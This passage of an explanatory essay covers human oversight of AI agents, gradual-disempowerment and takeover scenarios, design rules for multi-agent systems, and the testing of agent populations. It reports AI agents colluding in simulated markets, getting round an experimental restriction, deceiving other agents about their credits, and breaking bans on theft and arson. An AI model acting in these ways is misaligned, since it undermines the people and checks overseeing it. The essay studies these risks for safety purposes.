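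The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product, which now uses the automated check by default. Still, the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a person to approve every step. The 167 reviewers in the earlier example would each see 120 requests an hour.

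The automated check has limits too. If it missed 11 per cent of harmful actions in the company with 500 agents, about five a day would get through. It would miss the same kinds of action in every agent. The check also evaluates each agent's actions separately, so it might approve 10,000 individually harmless car charges that together overload the grid.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often, so they do not simply lose interest. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic, found that new users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages, while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any manual approval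 in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this share rose with experience. Some of the rise may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. This can work well when one person watches one agent and problems become visible before they cause damage. It is much less promising when one person is responsible for 500 agents, or when an agent can delete a database in one step.

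### Society comes to depend on the agents

Loss of control can also take years. Suppose a housing office has 200 caseworkers, each handling 200 claims a month, and it hands the work to agents and keeps only 20 caseworkers. The office could still switch the agents off, but the remaining staff could handle only 4,000 of the 40,000 monthly claims, so 36,000 families a month would get no answer. By contrast, Moltbook could go offline for 44 hours because hardly anyone depended on it.

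Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done. The system would also be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single agent is to blame. In the first, companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, then replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Their products are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court. By the time people realise that these companies do not serve human interests, they rely on the companies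 for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

In Critch's other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same because the pressure to produce more has not changed. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off, and that person soon catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company would leave its customers to its competitors. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each agent safe.

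One of Critch's shorter stories is a warning about putting "a human in the loop". Two countries build systems that detect attacks, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. This happens whether the systems retaliate automatically or people make the final decision under orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A human decision adds no safety if the person has no independent information and no freedom to refuse.

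Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but that institutions also have to serve people because they depend on human labour. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of American GDP. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

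They expect losses of influence in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. If the state responds by paying everyone an income, people become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so those skills can disappear before the agents are good enough to replace them.

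In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens, while in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Each agent may follow its instructions throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues think making individual systems safe is not enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent and no defining event. Managing it would therefore have to happen largely after companies release their AI, for instance by making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

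### Would people let it happen?

Critch's stories depend on strong competition. One reader, in a review published with the essay, praises it but doubts that companies always make the most efficient change, since big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Another reader thinks the biggest dangers come from the goals of particular AI systems, and that Critch's essay distracts from those dangers. Competition alone also does not explain why a company would keep making things its owners do not want.

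Much depends on how much output a company loses by keeping humans in control. If it loses 1 per cent once, it stays slightly smaller than its rivals and can survive. If its annual growth falls from 15 to 5 per cent, it will be about a hundredth of its rivals' size after 50 years. There is little evidence about which case is more realistic. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check submitted about 25 per cent more code changes, but those users may have been more productive anyway, and more code does not always mean more profit.

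Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. Film and television writers have already used collective bargaining to demand limits on AI. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies use the technology. Jedlička therefore considers a uniform, worldwide loss of control unlikely.

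This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues on checks and balances, which they do discuss. They argue that the same connections can work against the public, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and culture. Differences between countries may not last either. In one of Critch's versions, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, often had only a short-lived effect.

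The two sides agree more than they seem to about the power to withdraw. Writers can strike effectively because studios need scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that power is strongest now and will shrink as AI replaces more work, so the objection applies better to the next few years than to the distant future. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of companies and workers whose income depends on AI and who would defend it against people it has left without jobs. Switching the agents off would then be a political fight, and that conflict could do serious damage before AI became powerful enough to take control.

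The slow route is still a forecast based on historical comparisons and imagined scenarios. The evidence for the faster routes is firmer, because Knight's staff failed to stop a router in time and the testers approved dangerous commands.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose that development stop before people give up all control. They sort AI systems into five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it selects tools; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance.

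Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because errors can build up when people make fewer decisions and have fewer chances to catch them. At the top level, an agent might be able to override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people. They base their argument on a review of products, surveys, news reports and research, and do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

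They also recognise that autonomy has benefits. One of their examples is an agent that helps a blind person use a busy staircase, which could hardly stop for approval before every action. The line they draw around full autonomy is also hard to apply. Claude Code constantly writes and runs code, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether an automated check limits it enough.

Anthropic's experiment is a strong argument against relying on a person to approve every command, but a weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues, who do not say human control has to take that form. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is a semi-autonomous arrangement.

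A more serious problem is that the five levels describe how much control a single system has, while many failures in this field come from simple programs. The two booksellers' pricing rules and Knight's router used no language model, and a ban on the top level would not have affected them. A ban would also need to bind every developer, since a company that held back alone would leave the market to its competitors.

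Such a ban would change little for many businesses today. Reid and colleagues found that companies already keep agents that deal with outsiders under tight limits, often with only one agent active at a time, and that highly autonomous agents have no clear use in that role yet. Consumers face fewer restrictions. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home can give it broad powers without anyone else's approval.

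## How can designers build social rules into agent systems?

Designers can prevent some failures before any agent runs by setting rules for what agents may do to one another. Agent researchers have worked on such rules since the early 1990s, and a small market shows how their methods differ. Suppose a website lets agents trade second-hand bicycles. Ana's agent offers her bicycle for £200. Ben's agent finds the offer but must ask Ben before paying, which takes a few minutes. Meanwhile, Ana's agent could raise the price or sell the bicycle to someone else.

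### Social laws

Ana's and Ben's agents could negotiate over how long the price will last, but they would have to do so again for every bicycle. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for a middle course between having one programmer write every agent, which is unrealistic in an open system, and letting programmers write whatever they like. In the second case, agents resolve each clash by negotiating, which they may have to do at every step, or by appealing to a central referee, which may get too many appeals to handle. A social law avoids much of this by ruling out some actions in advance. If every robot in a building keeps to the right, no two robots collide head-on, and they have nothing to negotiate.

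In the formal model, a social law is a set of constraints. Each constraint pairs an action *a* with a condition φ, and forbids *a* whenever φ is true. For example, the bicycle site could give an interested buyer a ten-minute hold and forbid raising the price or selling to another buyer while it lasts. Ben's agent could then plan the whole purchase.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents legally do. A ban on all sales would prevent every dispute over a sale, but it would fail this test because an agent that wants a bicycle could never buy one. A stricter law lets each agent rely more on the others but leaves it fewer actions to choose from.

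They calculated this trade-off for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Under their strictest law, all robots follow one winding path through every square. They never collide, but a robot may need almost *n*² steps to reach the square just behind it. A looser law sets one-way streets and rules of priority, and lets each robot choose its route. When the grid is large and has few robots, a trip of *n* steps takes about 3*n* under this law. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, that is roughly 3,000 steps instead of up to a million. The looser law requires more capable robots, because each has to detect others on neighbouring squares.

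Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method always does it in time polynomial in the number of states. But designers have to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, and it becomes manageable under certain restrictions, such as short plans and few important states. In *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible. For example, if buyers never need more than five minutes, a ten-minute hold restricts Ana for no benefit.

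The model assumes that every agent obeys, so it has no way to detect a breach. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a rogue agent could do. Tennenholtz (1998) added that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. For example, if another buyer offers £230 during Ben's hold, Ana's agent gains £30 by breaking the law. If the site catches half of all breaches and lets the sale stand, it needs a fine of more than £60 to make breaches unprofitable on average.

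### Roles and rules for the whole organisation

The simplest social laws apply to all agents alike, but agents in a market have different roles, such as buyer, seller and perhaps auctioneer. *Developing multiagent systems* (Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2003) therefore treats a multi-agent system as an organisation. With its design method, Gaia, designers specify the roles in the organisation, the interactions between them and the rules that apply to the organisation as a whole.

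In *Experiencing AUML in the Gaia Methodology*, Cernuzzi and Zambonelli applied Gaia to a marketplace for agents. They list what the auctioneer role may do, such as read the seller's offer and change the highest price. The role must also present the offer to bidders, collect their bids, and then accept a price or ask for a new bid.

Two of their rules apply to the whole organisation. An auctioneer may not bid in an auction it runs, and bidders may not deal directly with the seller, since they could collude to push up the price. Describing each role separately would not produce the first rule, because each role can be fair on its own but an agent that holds both can cheat. *Task*, an online guide to this step of Gaia, separates rules that must hold at all times from rules about the order of events. On the bicycle site, the ban on bidding in one's own auction would be of the first type, and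 a requirement to verify a seller before listing a bicycle would be of the second.

In an open market, designers also have to decide which unknown agents may enter, in what role, and which selfish acts to forbid, since some, such as haggling, are part of trading. *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, advises settling such rules before choosing the organisation's structure, because the structure is more likely to change. For example, the chair of a small conference can assign papers directly to reviewers, but a larger conference needs a layer of managers. The rule that nobody should review their own paper applies at both sizes. Similarly, the bicycle site could start with fixed prices and add auctions later without rewriting its rules on who may enter.

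Gaia produces a specification, which programmers implement with other tools. It doesn't detect breaches, so somebody has to write the checks. Those checks are only as reliable as the site's records of who owns each agent. Ana could register a second agent under another name and use it to bid against Ben. This is a realistic problem, because owners on Moltbook had registered an average of 88 agents each.

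The rules also make the system less flexible. A ban on contact between bidders and sellers makes collusion harder but also stops Ben's agent from asking whether the frame would fit a tall rider. The site would have to pass such questions through the auctioneer.

### Electronic institutions

A site can make it impossible for agents to break some rules, rather than rely on programmers to follow a specification. Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, describe software that sits between the agents and passes on only permitted messages. They call such a system an electronic institution.

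The designers of an electronic institution define a common vocabulary, a set of roles and a series of "scenes". Each scene is a meeting with its own protocol, which determines who may send which message and when. The designers also set the conditions for moving from one scene to the next. A program called AMELI keeps track of what has happened and rejects any attempted action that breaks the rules. Before the institution opens, designers can test it with simulated agents.

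The bicycle site might have scenes for registration, bidding and payment. If Ben's agent bids £210, AMELI passes the bid to the auctioneer. It blocks a later bid of £190 or a private message to Ana's agent, so the site doesn't have to detect these breaches afterwards.

Sierra and colleagues used their tools in a system for Mediterranean fish auctions, where the price falls by four quotes a second until somebody bids or it reaches a minimum. Buyers used to have to attend in person, so to bid at several ports at once they had to pay a representative at each. The new system lets software agents bid remotely in several auctions, with the same information and opportunities as the buyers in the hall. This shows that the approach can work alongside an existing market. However, Sierra and colleagues built the tools themselves, and they don't report how many agents used the system or how many illegal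 moves it stopped.

Fish auctions suit this method because they need only a few kinds of message. Bicycle sales are less predictable: Ben's agent might offer £180 and a good helmet, which Ana would accept, but a site that allows only a price would reject the offer. An electronic institution also checks whether a message is permitted, not whether it is true, so Ana's agent could claim that worn brakes are new. If the two agents arrange the sale by email, the institution has no record of it.

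An operator also has to run the software and set its rules. This gives the operator power over every trader and makes the market less open than one with no single party in charge.

### Commitments

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, and Amit Chopra, a frequent co-author, take a looser approach. They specify what the parties owe one another and leave them free to decide how to deliver it. The basic unit is a commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). It means that if the condition becomes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, gives the example of a buyer who commits to paying if the seller provides the goods. In the bicycle market, this would be

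C(Ben, Ana, Ana delivers the bicycle, Ben pays £200).

The commitment changes status as events happen:

| Event | Status of Ben's commitment |
|---|---|
| Ben's agent accepts the offer | Active but conditional: Ben owes nothing yet |
| Ana delivers the bicycle | Detached: Ben now owes £200 unconditionally |
| Ben pays, before or after delivery | Satisfied |
| Ana delivers and Ben never pays | Violated |
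| Ana never delivers and Ben never pays | Expired: Ben has broken no promise |

In practice, "never" needs a deadline, such as three days. Commitments can also contain other commitments. For example, Ana could promise that once Ben pays, a courier will owe him the delivery. If the bicycle then doesn't arrive, Ben knows the courier owes it to him.

This leaves the agents more freedom than an electronic institution that requires payment first. Ben can pay early and Ana can deliver early without either agent needing a new protocol. However, the site does not prevent late payment, and by the time Ben's payment is overdue, Ana has already handed over her bicycle.

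Detecting a breach depends on which events each agent can observe. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* points out that the creditor and the debtor must both be able to observe the events that decide the outcome. Suppose the courier leaves the bicycle with Ben's neighbour. Ana's agent receives a delivery notice and records a debt of £200, but Ben's agent has no record of a delivery. Both agents follow the commitment correctly and still disagree about whether Ben owes money. A delivery record that both agents can read would settle the disagreement.

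Accountability requires more than a log of actions. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) argue that established methods can trace who did something but do not help one party call another to account. The site's log might show that Ben's agent accepted the offer at 10:42. The commitment also entitles Ana to demand £200 or an explanation from Ben. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh describe accountability as a relation between principals, here Ana and Ben.

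### Is agency a property of a program?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and reject the idea that a single program can have agency at all. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that others grant and that makes no sense without accountability. On this view, calling something an agent partly means that others can praise or blame it, that it has rights and duties, and that it can answer for what it does.

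Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six required an agent to control its behaviour and direct it towards a goal. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, which was an obligation to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle chose the definitions as typical examples, so the count illustrates a way of thinking but does not measure how common it was.

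Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will use talk of "increasingly agentic" software to avoid blame. Suppose Ana's agent sells her bicycle to two people. The second buyer, told only that "the agent decided," would not know who owes the refund. Timaite and Castelle want society to license what such systems may do and settle who is answerable, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars.

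The argument is convincing about responsibility, and it supports naming Ana as the debtor instead of her software. It helps less in deciding what access to give a program. An agent that can move money needs stronger safeguards than one that only drafts offers, even if the same person answers for both. Timaite and Castelle partly allow for this distinction, because their framework covers what an agent can control and foresee as well as who holds it accountable. But they also say that agency is not a quantity that can rise or fall, and a designer choosing safeguards needs to compare programs by what they can do.

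### People who never joined the market

An agent system can harm someone even when all these methods work perfectly. Suppose a thief stole the bicycle from a woman called Carla before Ana bought it in good faith. Ana's agent respects the hold, the auctioneer places no bids, and Ben pays on time. Carla has no agent on the site and no role in its organisation, and neither trader has a commitment to her.

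A designer who asks who is affected before specifying any agents is more likely to think of Carla. The site could then require sellers to check the frame number against a register of stolen bicycles. Gaia would express this as a rule about the order of events. An electronic institution could keep a seller out of the bidding scene until the check was complete. A commitment could make the seller answerable to the site for a false number. Each method can express the rule, but none ensures that a designer will think of it.

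Bellman, Botev and colleagues, in *Socially-Sensitive Systems Design*, want designers to build social organisation, values and relations into a system explicitly, so that it can take them into account while it runs. They warn against turning every value into a number. When a nursery began fining parents who collected their children late, parents came even later, and later still after the nursery dropped the fines. The parents had apparently come to see lateness as something they could pay for rather than as inconsiderate.

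The £60 fine on the bicycle site could have the same effect. Ana might once have felt bound by a ten-minute promise, but now she could see £60 as the price of breaking it. An agent told only to maximise profit would treat the fine as a price from the start. Bellman and colleagues offer no tested alternative. Their paper sets out a position and a research programme, and leaves open how a program should represent values such as empathy or justice.

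Participatory methods let the people affected help choose the rules. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes a process in which users develop new social arrangements with the help of generative AI. The users then apply the arrangements repeatedly to a multi-agent system, look at the short-term and long-term results, and decide together which to adopt. For instance, buyers, sellers and a cyclists' group could compare how many sales fall through with a ten-minute hold and with an hour-long one.

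Pitt and Mertzani describe the process in lecture slides and report no trial of it there. It would have some difficulties in the bicycle market. People like Carla don't know in advance that a thief will take their bicycle, so someone else has to represent them. Buyers may want long holds while sellers want short ones, and a simulation can show both groups the consequences but can't determine whose interests matter more. The site's owner could also ignore the result, unless the participants had some say in what the site adopts.

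### Do language-model agents follow the rules they read?

Language-model agents make some social rules easier to build in, because designers can write them in ordinary language. A designer can write "describe the bicycle honestly", and the agent can apply the rule to a rusty chain that the specification doesn't mention. AMELI could not check such a rule, because it compares messages with a formal protocol. But a language-model agent can break a rule even after repeating it correctly.

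The experiment closest to the bicycle market comes from *Institutional AI*, which tested ways to stop language-model agents from colluding in a simulated market. The agents ran competing firms and chose how much to sell. The experiment used three versions of the market and ran each 90 times. The first had no rule against collusion. The second banned collusion in the agents' instructions. In the third, a separate program applied a public rulebook of permitted behaviour, penalties and ways to return to good standing, and imposed the penalties when it found evidence of collusion.

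The written ban made no reliable difference, while the enforced rulebook cut severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. This is good evidence that penalties can change what such agents do, but not that the agents accepted the norm, since the penalties also made collusion less profitable. A regulator of a real market would have more difficulty getting the evidence, because firms can hide their instructions and records.

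Rules can work without penalties when agents have little to gain by breaking them. Yuan and colleagues used labels to divide a shared resource among agents. The labels worked, but the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, and they had little reason to cheat once their shares were clear. Ana and Ben want different prices, so labeling Ana's agent "seller" won't stop it from breaking a hold when a better offer arrives.

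Agents can also break a rule when they have nothing to gain by it. Siu and colleagues saw this even when labels correctly showed each person's authority, and Wang and colleagues saw it even when the instructions repeated the user's rule.

On the bicycle site, software should therefore enforce the rules it can check from records, such as the ten-minute hold and the ban on selling a bicycle twice. The agents' instructions can cover honesty and politeness, which are harder to define in code. Because an agent may not follow those instructions, Ben still needs a way to return a bicycle whose brakes don't work.

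Strict enforcement, like the older methods, can't make an agent do what the rules allow. If Ana's and Ben's agents were as reluctant as those that Siu and colleagues tested, the bicycle market might have few legal sales as well as few illegal ones.

### Have developers forgotten the older research?

*When “Agentic” Goes Rogue*, an essay from January 2026, argues that today's dominant approach is to launch many loosely constrained agents and expect coordination to emerge. It says decades of research on multi-agent systems had already shown the need for explicit roles, norms, protocols and institutions. It compares agent systems to traffic, which depends on lanes and signals as well as capable drivers.

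The essay responds to an article in *Science* about malicious swarms of AI agents that spread propaganda, but its remedy is weakest against such swarms, because someone who builds one to deceive voters has no reason to give it honest norms. An electronic institution can refuse to admit such agents, but only on a site that has one. The argument applies better to companies that want their agents to behave well but have not designed how they should interact.

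Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, their report on a 2025 workshop for researchers who engineer such systems. They argue that more powerful models do not by themselves fix old engineering weaknesses, and that new abilities could even amplify problems such as complexity and unpredictability. When participants voted on the most important open challenges, modelling the environment received eight votes, explaining agents' behaviour seven and communication six. These are the priorities of a small, self-selected group with an interest in its own field, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge.

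The strongest evidence of neglect comes from code. Neither OpenClaw nor the related systems that Siu and colleagues examined gave the model a list of each person's permissions. Gaia would have required designers to specify such permissions for every role. Still, developers have kept some of the older ideas, often without the names. Coding tools commonly have one agent that assigns sub-tasks to others, which is a simple division into roles. Many companies also tightly limit the agents that deal with outsiders, so the essay's description of loosely constrained swarms does not fit all current practice.

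The older field is partly responsible. Its methods had few industrial users even before language models. In 2004, Cernuzzi and Zambonelli said the main obstacle to using their version of Gaia in industry was a lack of software tools. Rodriguez and colleagues still list building and maintaining large systems as an unsolved problem. They also accept that language-model agents may handle tasks that traditional agents and earlier learning systems could not, and they want to combine the approaches.

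Combining new agents with an older tool like AMELI will take extra work, because AMELI is designed for formal messages and Ana's and Ben's agents can haggle in ordinary English. If Ben's agent writes "£190 sounds good, I'll sort it out tonight", the site needs a way to determine whether Ben now owes £190. It could use a second language model to interpret the sentence, which might misread it. Or it could let the agents chat freely and treat an offer as binding only when they also send it in a fixed format, with a price, a deadline and the names of the people who will have to honour it.

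## How can a population of agents be tested, measured and stopped?

Even a market with good rules can behave unexpectedly once thousands of agents use it, and its operator can't look inside every agent to find out why. Franco Zambonelli and Andrea Omicini (2004), in *Challenges and Research Directions in Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, argued that engineers should instead measure the population as a whole and steer it from outside by adding components or changing the agents' environment. For example, a local grid operator that can't rewrite the software in 10,000 homes can still install a large battery or start the cheap rate at a different time in each street.

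### Measures of a whole population

Entropy measures how evenly agents spread over their options. If a share *p*ᵢ of them choose option *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose 1,000 household agents can each start charging a car in any of eight half-hour slots. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally popular slots that would have the same entropy:

| How the agents choose | Agents in the busiest slot | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of slots |
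|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all eight | 125 | 3.00 | 8.0 |
| Half in one slot, the rest evenly | 500 | 2.40 | 5.3 |
| 90 per cent in one slot, the rest evenly | 900 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

If the last figure falls from 8 to 5.3 over a few weeks, the agents are bunching together, and the operator can stagger the cheap rate before a transformer overloads. Peak load is a simpler warning for a single transformer. Entropy is more useful where there is no obvious physical limit, such as when measuring the variety of trading strategies or underlying models in a market.

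Connectivity indicates how far a problem could spread between agents. One measure of it is the share of agents in the largest linked group. In a large network with random links, no group contains a sizeable share of the agents if they average fewer than one link each. The largest group contains 58 per cent of agents when the average is 1.5 links, and 80 per cent when it is two.

An exchange can measure price stability by how much prices have moved in the last few minutes. But two pricing agents that have learned to punish each other's price cuts may keep prices perfectly steady, so a market with collusion would look healthy by this measure.

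Calculating such figures requires data on the whole population, which usually only an exchange, a grid operator or a platform has. Collecting the data takes away some privacy, since charging times show when a family is at home. The figures also leave out people outside the population, such as a tenant who has given up looking for a flat.

### Simulated markets

Developers can measure a population of agents before it exists by simulating it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, ask about prices and features, and pay. Businesses' agents answer questions and make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

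An order has value to a customer only if it meets every requirement, in which case it is worth twice the average price of its items. If the items usually cost $15, a suitable meal is worth $30, and a customer who pays $14 for it gains $16. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $14.

When the agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

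The agents also chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, so a restaurant could gain more from a quicker agent than from better food.

A test with one customer and one restaurant would have missed this bias, because there would have been no second offer. The market might reduce the bias by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. This could work because the stronger models in the simulation showed little preference for businesses at the top of a search list, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it.

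These models are more than a year old, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the tests with newer models. A more lasting weakness is that neither the agents nor the market adapted after earlier rounds. In a real market, restaurants would soon notice that being fast wins customers, and customers' agents might learn to wait.

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to most simulations of language-model agents. They argue that fixed tasks, closed environments and narrow scores can't represent a society in which agents change their surroundings and then adapt to those changes. They want scenarios that develop as the simulation runs and agents that can revise their roles and norms.

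Their paper is a position paper with no experiments. It also presents unpredictability as desirable, which suits a researcher studying how societies change better than a company deciding whether to release a product. The company needs to repeat the failed run with one change to find out whether a repair works. An open-ended simulation can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but a fixed simulation is better for testing repairs.

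Either kind of test can mislead if the agents don't stay within its limits. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents got round an experimental restriction while working on their tasks. An effect that had looked statistically significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction outside the agents' control. Keeping agents apart during a test can also mislead, because they may communicate when they have the chance. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), which covers 13 models from five developers, some groups had a message board that nobody told them to use, and agents communicated anyway.

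### Staged release

A developer can also release agents to a few users first, but the choice of users matters. Suppose a town has ten streets of 40 homes, and each street's transformer can charge ten cars at once. If 40 homes spread across the town get the agent, each street has about four of them, and no transformer overloads even if they all charge together. If all 40 homes are on one street, its transformer overloads the first time electricity is cheap and the agents all start charging, so the developer finds the problem during the trial.

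The second plan puts the whole risk on one street, so the operator needs a way to override the chargers. The Alberta trial avoided that risk by assigning cars to imaginary transformers, and found the midnight overloads with only 202 cars. Staged release takes time, and a company in a race may not want to wait. It also can't reveal failures that occur only with more agents than the largest stage contains, or rare events that don't happen during the trial.

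### Mixing different developers' models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied how different models behave together, using simulated towns run by their company, Emergence AI. Bansal and colleagues compared models but did not study this. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. An agent "died" if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

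All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns. The Grok town died out within four days, and no agent in the GPT-5-mini town lasted to the end. Three survived in the mixed town. The share of actions that broke the rules also depended on the company an agent kept:

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
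| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. The change in Grok is large enough to take seriously, but the change in Claude is not, because it rests on three violations in 8,168 actions. The figures come from one run per town, although other runs followed the same general pattern. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations and the third committed three, so an agent's model alone is a poor predictor of its behavior.

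The choice of measure also mattered. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. Typically, an agent begged for credits and said it had none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. Automated detection was unreliable. A language model flagged 28 cases of deception in the mixed town, but the records confirmed only 12.

The towns had clearly diverged within a week, so a short trial might give early warning, but five towns are too few to establish that. They also cover few of the possible mixtures, because ten agents can divide among four models in 286 ways, without counting changes to their roles. Anyone who can pay for several models can run such tests, though Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions to limit the cost. Passing a test also can't show for certain how agents will behave after next month's model update or under a stranger's private instructions.

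### Limits on spending, speed and conversation

Since testing can't cover every mixture of agents, operators also need limits that work while agents are running. An owner or a bank can set a spending cap. A cap of £50 a day protects one family from an expensive mistake, but it also stops their agent from paying for an emergency plumber. It does not limit the population as a whole, because 10,000 agents can still spend £500,000 a day on the same thing.

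Platforms can limit how often an agent acts. Two customer-service agents that answer each other every two seconds exchange 43,200 messages a day. If each can send only ten an hour, the total falls to 480. But the same limit would delay genuine messages during a power cut, when thousands of people need answers at once. Rate limits also don't stop slow loops. The two booksellers changed their prices about once a day, so no ordinary rate limit would have stopped the textbook's price from reaching $23.7 million.

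Rules for ending conversations deal with repetition more directly. A platform can close an exchange after 20 messages unless a person extends it, though this will end some useful negotiations too early. It can also attach a counter to messages that agents pass on, which falls by one at each step. If each agent sets off 1.2 others on average, a message limited to five steps reaches about ten agents, including the first, before it stops. However, a language-model agent that retells the message in its own words may start a new count.

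These limits have to be enforced outside the agents. In Emergence World, the software blocked agents from voting anywhere but the town hall, no matter what the model wrote. The bans on theft and arson existed only as text, and agents broke them repeatedly.

### When do circuit breakers calm a market?

A circuit breaker acts on the whole population when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 is one example, but most of the evidence concerns longer halts across entire stock markets. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

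The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges and several large trading firms reviewed these halts in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They found that prices moved less from second to second soon after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The index still closed more than 7 per cent down on three of the four days, including a 12 per cent fall on 16 March.

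A circuit breaker can also make prices fall sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this "magnet effect" works. Investors who expect a halt know they won't be able to sell during it, whatever the news, so some sell early. Prices then have to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that the researchers checked this against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings grew at an increasing rate as the market approached the threshold.

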